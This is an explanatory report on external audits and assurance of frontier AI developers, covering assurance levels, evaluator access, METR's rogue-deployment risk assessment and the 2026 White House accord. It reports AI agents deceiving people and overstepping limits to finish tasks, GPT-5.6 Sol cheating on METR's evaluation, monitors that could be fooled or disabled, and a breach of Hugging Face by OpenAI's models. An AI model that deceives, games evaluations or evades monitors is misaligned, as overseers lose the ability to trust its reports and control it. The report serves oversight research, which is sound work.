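This is a good answer to the hazard-list example, but it doesn't address the complaint about missing evidence, because Bloomfield and Rushby also demonstrate their method mainly on illustrative examples. In one of these, adding static analysis, which examines code without running it, oddly lowers confidence in a claim below what testing gives by itself. Testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, so together they give 99.5% if they are independent. The method then multiplies this by the assessor's 90%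 confidence that the two are adequately diverse, which gives about 89.5%. The tests would still be worth something if the two methods overlapped, so this result seems too low.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) quantified confidence in part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the claim was that the developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer would have to detect a new kind of attack, update the safety case and take the system offline. The researchers' confidence in these steps was 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to about 22%. Because the claim depends on all three steps, each one adds doubt, unlike the legs of a multi-legged argument. The researchers expected high confidence to be very hard to reach, and suggested that several diverse sub-arguments might do better.

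Barrett and colleagues used likelihood-ratio reasoning in their review of DeepMind's safety case but chose not to publish numbers because the probabilities were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing, which more precise arithmetic wouldn't settle. They instead graded the evidence in words, such as "weak" or "moderate" confirmation. The two team members who did this work found the process valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but said the outputs were "not directly useful".

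Numbers are probably most useful for finding which assumptions matter. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two lines of evidence that each provide 49% confidence. Together they could provide anything from 49%, if they cover exactly the same concerns, to 98%, if they don't overlap. An assessor who sees that range knows to investigate the overlap before collecting more evidence of either kind.

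Rough numbers are sometimes enough for a decision. Under a rule Kaur sets out, if releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only when the odds of safety are at least 100 to 1, or a probability of about 99%. Starting from a 70% probability of safety, reaching that threshold takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 43. The two checks in the worked example give at most 5.7, so the developer should wait for more evidence whether or not the checks miss the same problems.

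## Graded schemes: how much confidence an assessment justifies

A graded scheme replaces likelihood ratios when nobody can estimate them well. It classifies an assessment by features that are easier to establish, such as its length and the auditors' access, and readers use these to judge how much to rely on the result.

The most detailed scheme for AI is the set of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026. The levels apply to the audit rather than the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

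### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors at each level also get the access provided at lower levels. The last column gives the proposal's own estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with its filters on or off; a few internal documents; written statements from the company | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
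| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; safety cases and decision records; interviews across several departments | Early to mid-2026, given investment in protecting trade secrets and standardising methods |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
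| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; inspections of buildings at short notice | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues assumed that large investments would begin soon when they estimated dates for the two highest levels. They also estimated, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels might cost several million dollars a year. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of leading systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

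| Level | Example of a conclusion | What auditors can detect | What they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
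| AAL-2 | The auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Sloppiness; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas that nobody sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | The auditors can see every major training run, and the company's use of computing power leaves no room for a large hidden one | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
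| AAL-4 | Hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even if it tried to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The top level has no precedent in ordinary auditing. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from arms control and think governments might need it to check an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

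### What auditors take on trust

The levels don't correspond to the five methods. Auditors combine the methods at every level, but they apply them to different material.

| Method | AAL-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 and AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review | Documents that the company provides | Safety cases, release checklists and decision records | Major decisions as the company makes them |
| Exploit run | Limited red-teaming | Extensive red-teaming of chosen targets | At AAL-4, attacks on the verification systems themselves |
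| Sandbox testing | The auditors' own tests of dangerous abilities | Reruns of some company tests; checks for deliberate underperformance | Automated checks for changes in behaviour; study of models' internals |
| External peer review | One small outside team | An accredited lead auditor, perhaps with specialist subcontractors | Several accredited auditors or independent teams |
| Deployment review | Limited information about decisions on the system | Checks that the audited model is the one in use | Continuous monitoring of deployments |

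Higher levels differ mainly in that auditors take less on the company's word. Suppose they run the same attacks on a safeguard at each level and fail to break it. At AAL-1, they have only the company's assurance that customers get the same model with the same filters. At AAL-2, they compare statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models, which would probably expose a mix-up. At AAL-3, automated monitoring alerts them if the company later loosens the filters. At AAL-4, tamper-evident logs and hardware checks should reveal if the company secretly runs an unfiltered copy.

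Even at the higher levels, auditors rely on some assumptions. At AAL-2, they assume that the areas they sample are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

A thousand more jailbreak attempts wouldn't raise an audit from AAL-1 to AAL-2, although a customer who already trusts the company might value them more than a better check for fraud. An audit also can't reach a high level just by not relying on the company's word. Someone who buys a product anonymously and attacks it takes almost nothing on trust, but learns only about that product.

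### Abstraction error

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that comes from treating a part of something as if it were the whole. In their clearest example, an auditor examines only a company's public interface, finds logins, request limits and monitoring for abuse, and truthfully reports that the interface's security is good. But the company may have left its training systems and stored model weights poorly protected, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those safeguards. At least two leading AI companies have already had research stolen.

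Auditors can make the same mistake in other ways:

- They may judge all of a company's models by its flagship product, and overlook an internal tool with broader permissions.
- The company may change the system after the audit, for example by adding a tool or relaxing a filter.
- Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help when other software divides the task into many small steps.

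The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows what a narrow audit can miss. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models secretly work against their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Testing at that stage couldn't have caught or prevented this breach, which arose months earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside AI companies and would do some of that work itself, so it has an interest in the argument, but the argument is sound.

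### Whether anyone has gone beyond the first level

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's critical review of May 2026 was a similar kind of assessment, and it shows why an assessment's level should not be confused with its conclusion.

No published assessment seems to have a label of AAL-2 or higher, although the period in which AAL-2 was supposed to become feasible has passed. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) still discussed the levels as a proposal, the one with the widest scope in the literature.

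METR's autumn investigation at Anthropic was long and deep enough for AAL-2, but it concerned the pace of research. An AAL-2 auditor would also rerun some of the company's safety tests, attack its safeguards and check which models were in use. The six METR employees with broad access to Anthropic's internal systems could perhaps do all this, but the assurance level would depend on which checks they actually carried out.

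OpenAI has also begun to give outside assessors access to its internal work. Apollo Research announced on 16 November, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's outside assessors can have access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs.

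That is longer than a typical AAL-1 audit and in some respects deeper. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or commercial reasons, and will choose which employees Apollo may interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. These terms weaken the AAL-2 assumption that the sampled areas are representative, because OpenAI influences the sample. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

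Apollo has the right to explain publicly how its work was limited, which should help readers judge the result. They may still struggle to assign the assessment an AAL, because it resembles an audit at AAL-2 or higher in duration and access but covers only one kind of risk. An AAL-2 audit also covers the company's practices more broadly.

### Other ways to classify an assessment

The Frontier Model Forum avoids this problem because it sorts assessments by three purposes without ranking them. The purposes are confirmation of the developer's own work, robustness (testing the same claim by other methods) and supplementation of the developer's expertise or staff.

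Suppose a developer tests its model with microbiology questions and concludes that the model can't help build a weapon. Assessors who rerun the test might find a scoring error or discover that small changes to the prompts alter the result. But if the questions measure the wrong ability, even a perfect rerun will reproduce the misleading score. A methodology review could expose that flaw, and a robustness assessment could replace the questions with realistic laboratory problems. In supplementation, a biologist might help write better questions from the start, which could improve the test a great deal but wouldn't give outsiders an independent check on the result.

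The Forum suggests matching the work to the risk. Confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, while a model near or past the threshold may also need a robustness assessment. This is advice about when to use each function, and it doesn't imply that robustness testing always provides more confidence.

Information security has a scheme that grades each assessment method separately. NIST's Special Publication 800-53A is a guide to assessing security controls, the measures that protect information systems. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, which accompanies older editions of the guide, describes three methods: examine, interview and test. Assessors choose a depth and a coverage for each method, and both can be basic, focused or comprehensive. For documents, basic depth means looking for required content and obvious errors, while comprehensive depth means thoroughly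 analyzing whether the document is correct and complete. Basic coverage is a representative sample, focused coverage adds items especially important to the question, and comprehensive coverage adds still more items.

Separate settings for depth and coverage are useful because they reveal different problems. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether an AI company followed its safety procedure for 40 releases. If the assessor reads the records of two releases line by line, they may notice that an executive signed an approval after the model went on sale. If they skim all 40, they may find that six have no approval. On a single scale, both could count as moderate effort. NIST doesn't expect assessors to use every method, and lets organisations choose the combination that will answer their question at reasonable cost.

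Accountants grade the strength of the conclusion instead. For limited assurance, they do less work and report only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to say that, in their opinion, the claim is right, though still without certainty. Brundage and colleagues adopted the term "limited assurance" for AAL-1, though they acknowledge that work at this level wouldn't qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. In their example conclusion, the auditors likewise report that they found no evidence of a dangerous ability.

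Accountants also separate a control's design from its operation. In a "Type 1" report, the auditor judges whether a company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a "Type 2" report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The distinction matters for AI safeguards. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for about 11 months in contractors' conversations. The filters might have passed a review of their design, but an auditor who sampled those conversations over the period would have had a good chance of finding the gap.

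Even a good Type 2 result can quickly become outdated if the company keeps changing its models. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to specify the model version and settings it covers, and to lapse or drop to a lower grade after an important change. They propose that auditors examine a company's governance once or twice a year, begin a new review after a major release or serious incident, and monitor settings and behaviour continuously. They concede there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new certification.

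### What more time and information buy

Charnock and colleagues grade access separately from the conclusions it supports. Their three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, describe only what a company gives its evaluators and are separate from the similarly named AALs. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. All three give evaluators at least 20 business days, the minimum that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

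With one to three weeks, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. They seldom have time to design a new test, build the software that a model needs to perform at its best, or repeat a run that failed for technical reasons. A longer evaluation lets them do these things, which makes a low score better evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested. However, it can delay the release, and the company may keep changing the model during that time, so the evaluators could have reliable results for a version that nobody will use.

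Information about a model helps evaluators choose tests and interpret the results. If they know what the training data contained, they can guess which dangerous skills the model might have learned and test for those. If they can read the developer's standing instructions to the model, they can tell whether it failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it was instructed to refuse. They can use full records of the developer's own tests to find wrong methods or selective reporting, and details of the safeguards to decide where to attack.

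Extra information is of little use to people who don't have time to read it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved. Mother Jones reports that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

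Deeper access can partly make up for a short schedule. Suppose a model would give a dangerous one-word answer to a question 0.3% of the time. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers needs about 1,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous one. An evaluator who can read the probabilities of possible next words could find that 0.3% probability with a single query. But Charnock and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of access don't appear to substitute for each other. For example, evaluators with black-box access may miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, even if they have the complete training data.

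Goyal and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion by experiment. They trained small neural networks as auditors, then varied how much of the audited model the auditors could see, how many queries they got and how large they were, using size to represent computing power.

| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing power |
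| Detect a developer that passes off the answer to one query as the answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internals, especially its early layers |
| Detect lies | Four large language models | Access to one internal layer; more queries and computing power helped modestly |

On some tasks, auditors with less access could make up for this with more queries or computing power. When lie detectors were tested on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on, more access didn't always help, but more computing power still did.

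The experiments are good evidence that the most useful kind of access depends on the question, so a company that offers white-box access isn't necessarily offering what a particular audit needs. They don't refute Charnock and colleagues, who were writing about tests for dangerous abilities, because none of the three tasks was a test of that kind. Two of the tasks also used very small models, and the researchers didn't vary the time available. The artificial auditors learned from examples with known answers, which auditors of a new model often won't have.

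### One label or several

The strongest practical reason for a single scale is that most people who rely on an audit won't read it. A hospital choosing between two models could easily see that one has an AAL-1 audit and the other an AAL-2 audit, but would find it much harder to compare the depth and coverage of every method in two long reports. Brundage, who co-founded a nonprofit to promote AI auditing, argues in *The Launch of AVERI* that the field needs standard frameworks that let people compare audits.

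A common scale would also help lawmakers. California's governor has asked experts whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Six large AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under a White House accord, Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). NPR found in September that outside evaluators had no uniform rules. Without a common scale, a company could use the term "independent audit" for both a week of black-box tests and a year of full access.

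Readers can't tell from a single label which question the auditors asked. Two companies could both have AAL-2 audits, one of its biological safeguards and the other of its release procedure, and the hospital might assume the audits are equivalent. A company could also choose the question on which it expects to do best, pay for a thorough audit of that, and advertise the level. In the original proposal's examples, the AAL-1 conclusion concerns a model's hacking ability while the AAL-3 conclusion concerns undisclosed training runs, so someone who sees "AAL-3" can't assume that anyone tested the model for hacking.

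Kim and colleagues rate every stage of an AI system's development and use from 1 to 4, and the lowest rating becomes the overall rating. A 1 means that the assessors had inadequate access, and a 2 means that they had enough access but the work fell below basic industry expectations. A company therefore can't use an excellent result at one stage to offset refusing access to another. Because the overall rating doesn't identify the weak stage, Kim and colleagues also report the rating for each stage.

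An AAL would be more informative if auditors attached it to a particular claim, as in "AAL-2 for the claim that the safeguards stop novices from getting help with biological weapons, in the version on sale in November 2026". Brundage and colleagues already want audit reports to state their scope and assumptions, and Apollo Research, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), proposes organising assessments around the developer's claims. Companies will presumably shorten the result to "AAL-2" in their advertising, so a customer should ask for the full wording before comparing two audits.

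## Assurance programmes in operation

In early 2026, METR used all five methods to assess the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in their own work, which may run on models that nobody outside the companies has tried. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

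Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public details METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

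METR assesses the company rather than a particular model, and plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for a release.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence the way a detective might. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what went into each part.

| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, companies' accounts of internal use | They could finish some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary |
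| Motive: might they try something harmful? | Incidents from public reports, companies' private disclosures and METR's own tests; information about training | On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish, or to seem to finish; METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed? | Details of the models' design, tests without written reasoning, descriptions of monitoring | The models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring it would probably work; existing monitors caught many problems but varied in quality and could be fooled or disabled |

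METR relied more on real incidents when assessing motive, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour or benchmarks of what models tend to do. That seems wise, given how often models recognise a staged test. A METR researcher also tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made a serious effort to shut it down.

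A rogue deployment needs all three elements, so a company is safe from one if any element is reliably missing. METR found none reliably missing for a small deployment. Its reassurance about large ones depends heavily on the agents' weakness at strategy and stealth. This evidence is fairly strong because METR could test those abilities itself, but the abilities are likely to improve. METR expected rogue deployments to become much harder to stop within months, so its spring conclusion cannot be assumed to hold for the models that companies are using now. It tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

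The evidence on motive and opportunity depends more on what the companies knew and disclosed. A company whose monitoring misses most misbehaviour will have few incidents to report, so its agents will look better behaved than another company's, even though their misbehaviour is more likely to go undetected. METR also asked how the monitoring worked, which should help it spot such a company.

### What the companies could remove

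Participants had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR also lists several ways in which they could still affect what readers learned:

- A company could leave the pilot without any public notice, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
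- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

The companies also saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits in response. METR says its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced the pilot's design and METR's decisions during it. It stands by its conclusions, but says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

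Silent exit could do the most damage, because readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. If two of ten companies had alarming results and one of them withdrew, the published report would show a problem at one company in nine instead of two in ten, even though every statement in it could be true. There is no sign that this happened in the pilot, and some companies might have refused to take part without the option to leave silently.

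METR's restraint about unflattering claims is harder to judge. Leaving out an indefensible claim is good practice, but whether a claim is "not particularly relevant" is a matter of opinion, and METR formed that opinion while it needed the companies' cooperation. METR's reluctance to compare the companies also makes the report less useful to a customer who wants to know which of the four has the weakest monitoring.

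In its progress report, METR calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far. It says the depth of access let it set limits on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. The risk report may not need those caveats about access, but it has many about disclosure.

### The White House accord

METR's pilot depended on four companies volunteering. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business) made outside assessment a general commitment by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

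1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

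The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to the National Law Review, it creates no penalties or certification, and no federal agency supervises compliance. The signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's steps into law.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. Stan reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

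A company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will presumably check. An auditor who started after New Year's Day would have 19 US working days before the end of January, and the AEF-1 standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs 20. Boards will therefore probably have little outside evidence to consider at their first meetings. The auditors have no set finish date.

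The accord's larger gap is in what it requires. The National Law Review points out that it contains no testing methods, auditor qualifications, independence standards or reporting requirements, and that companies don't have to publish the results. The accord also doesn't specify what the board committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem.

Even the subject of the audit is slightly unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. In the White House's December statement, quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". These are different jobs, since an auditor could confirm that every control operated as designed without learning whether the model can help someone make a weapon. A team that tested only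 the model could also miss a monitor that had been off for months.

### Critics and defenders of the accord

Audit firms quickly criticised these omissions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigour. She gives the example of a firm that helps to design a company's safety controls, then accepts a narrow assignment to evaluate them and writes a favourable report, which customers might take as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the quality of their work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also called for rules. On this view, a credible market protects the public and keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful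 ones.

Both firms have a commercial interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Accreditation rules could bring Schellman business and keep out competitors, including nonprofits that know more about AI than about auditing. But anyone can confirm the omissions by reading the accord, and Desai concedes that auditors like hers aren't automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. She thinks the work needs both technical evaluators and people with experience of internal controls.

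*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes nearly the opposite view of qualifications. It counts it as a strength that companies can pick any auditor, with no government licence required, because licensing can be rigid and slow innovation. It also suggests that the accord may be partly enforceable, since the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks a public promise.

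Rigid rules are a danger in a field where methods change every few months. The enforcement argument is weaker, because the commission would need a promise specific enough that it could show a company had broken it. A company that promises to hire an external auditor keeps that promise by hiring one, even if the auditor does very little. Requiring companies to disclose the audit's scope, methods and any conflicts of interest would make the promise more specific without a licensing system.

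David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. She also reports that officials distrusted many evaluators because the evaluators had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development.

The second objection usually gets too little attention. Most worries about independence concern assessors who go easy on a company, but an assessor who already believes that AI is extremely dangerous might be too harsh. Publishing methods and raw results helps against both biases.

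Evaluations can produce bad measurements. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated how long a task the model could handle, as it had for GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the result depended mainly on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Task length at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
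| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR (2026) published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. A pseudoscientist would have been less likely to do this than to publish only the most convenient figure. But the result supports Krywko's milder complaint in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

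### Outside assessment in law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific than the accord. Companies can sign it to show that they meet certain duties under EU law. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless they have shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one or they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

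Under the code, evaluators should also have adequate time, computing power and engineering support, and relevant information about the training data and the developer's earlier test results. Adequate access can include the model's internals and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. This protects the evaluators' privacy and the tests, since a developer that saw the questions could train its next model on them.

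These rules are well suited to sandbox tests and exploit runs by outsiders. The second exception could become a large loophole while evaluators are scarce, depending on how strictly regulators interpret "reasonable efforts".

The two best-known American state laws require much less outside scrutiny. California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, makes large developers publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also relies on developers' own safety protocols and doesn't require an independent audit.

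Both laws also provide material for desk review and deployment review. Desk reviewers can read the published frameworks, and deployment reviewers can draw on the requirement that developers report serious safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But the developer writes the documents and usually discovers the incidents, so an outsider may have no independent way to check either.

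| Programme | What it requires | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Assessment of models for systemic risk | The developer and, with two exceptions, independent evaluators |
| SB 53 | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports | The developer |
| RAISE Act | Safety protocol, incident reports | The developer |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls and a check on whether they work | The developer, an external auditor and a board committee |

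A company that followed both the EU code and the accord would get outside checks on its models and its controls. Neither the code nor the accord would guarantee the public a full account of the results.

### Who pays and who chooses

Independence affects how much weight any of this evidence deserves. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison shows how widely the terms differed. Much of the comparison is based on the companies' own survey answers.

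| Company and model | Outside testers named? | Longest continuous access before release | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Not stated | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes | Two to three weeks | Evaluators, with approval for pre-release work; freely for their own tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | Three to five weeks | The company's own experts rated the severity of harms and wrote internal reports |
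| xAI, Grok 4 | No | More than five weeks | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Yes | Not stated | Evaluators, freely after release |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

No company did best on every term. xAI gave the longest access but didn't name its testers, so readers couldn't check their skills or conflicts of interest. Z.ai had the most generous publication rule, but the one tester it named is subordinate to a Chinese government ministry, so that tester may be independent of the company but not of the state. At Google DeepMind, outside testers chose their own methods, but employees decided how serious the findings were, so the review lacked the outside judgement that makes external peer review valuable.

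Google DeepMind paid its evaluators. Payment is the most obvious threat to evaluators' independence, but refusing it doesn't remove every threat. METR takes no direct payment from AI companies, yet it held back in its risk report partly to preserve its relationships with them.

A company can influence an outside assessment without paying the assessor, as the terms of OpenAI's newest assessments show. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December 2026 reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, the lab accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for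 and what OpenAI refused, which should make an unreasonable refusal embarrassing.

OpenAI also has a say in whom assessors talk to. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who contact it but aren't on an approved list, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

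METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report showed how useful conversations with staff can be, but employees may be less candid if they need approval to talk or if their employer will know about the conversation.

What assessors are asked to examine matters at least as much as who they are. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the survey METR had proposed. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Yet ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that this work supports its commitments under the accord, whose third layer concerns whether a company's controls work. Apollo's work on detecting subversion is relevant to that layer, as is a broader test of monitoring that OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed on. The rest of the programme mostly covers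 the models and OpenAI's tests of them.

Goodfire, the fourth assessor, least resembles an independent auditor. It will analyse models' internals during training to help OpenAI debug them and improve their alignment, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. This work could make the models safer, but under Desai's standard, a firm that helps to build something shouldn't certify it.

### Who may publish

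Publication rights can change what a result means even when its wording stays the same. In the earlier worked example, a faulty safeguard had a 25% chance of passing an exploit run, and one clean run raised confidence in the safeguard from 70% to 90%.

Now suppose that the developer hires three teams whose errors are independent, and may publish whichever report it likes. If the safeguard works, at least one report will almost certainly be clean. If it doesn't, the chance of at least one clean report is still:

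1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%

The likelihood ratio of the published report falls from 3.8 to about 1.7, and confidence rises only to 80%. If all three teams had to publish and all three reports were clean, the ratio would be about 55 and confidence would exceed 99%. A reader who sees one clean report therefore needs to know how many other reports there were and whether the developer could have suppressed them.

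The newer agreements limit what developers can suppress, though in different ways.

| Assessment in 2026 | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|
| METR, four companies | No approval of the public report; companies could remove their non-public information or withdraw silently |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Apollo Research, OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
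| Transluce, OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; no results about internal-only models |

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol came out a month after its report on the four companies but was done on worse terms, so the earlier report's terms hadn't become the norm. METR understood informally that OpenAI was reviewing the evaluation only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

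OpenAI's right to veto the conclusion mattered more than usual because METR's own measurement had failed. METR based its conclusion that the model couldn't fully automate AI research partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI therefore had a good deal of influence over both the evidence and the conclusion.

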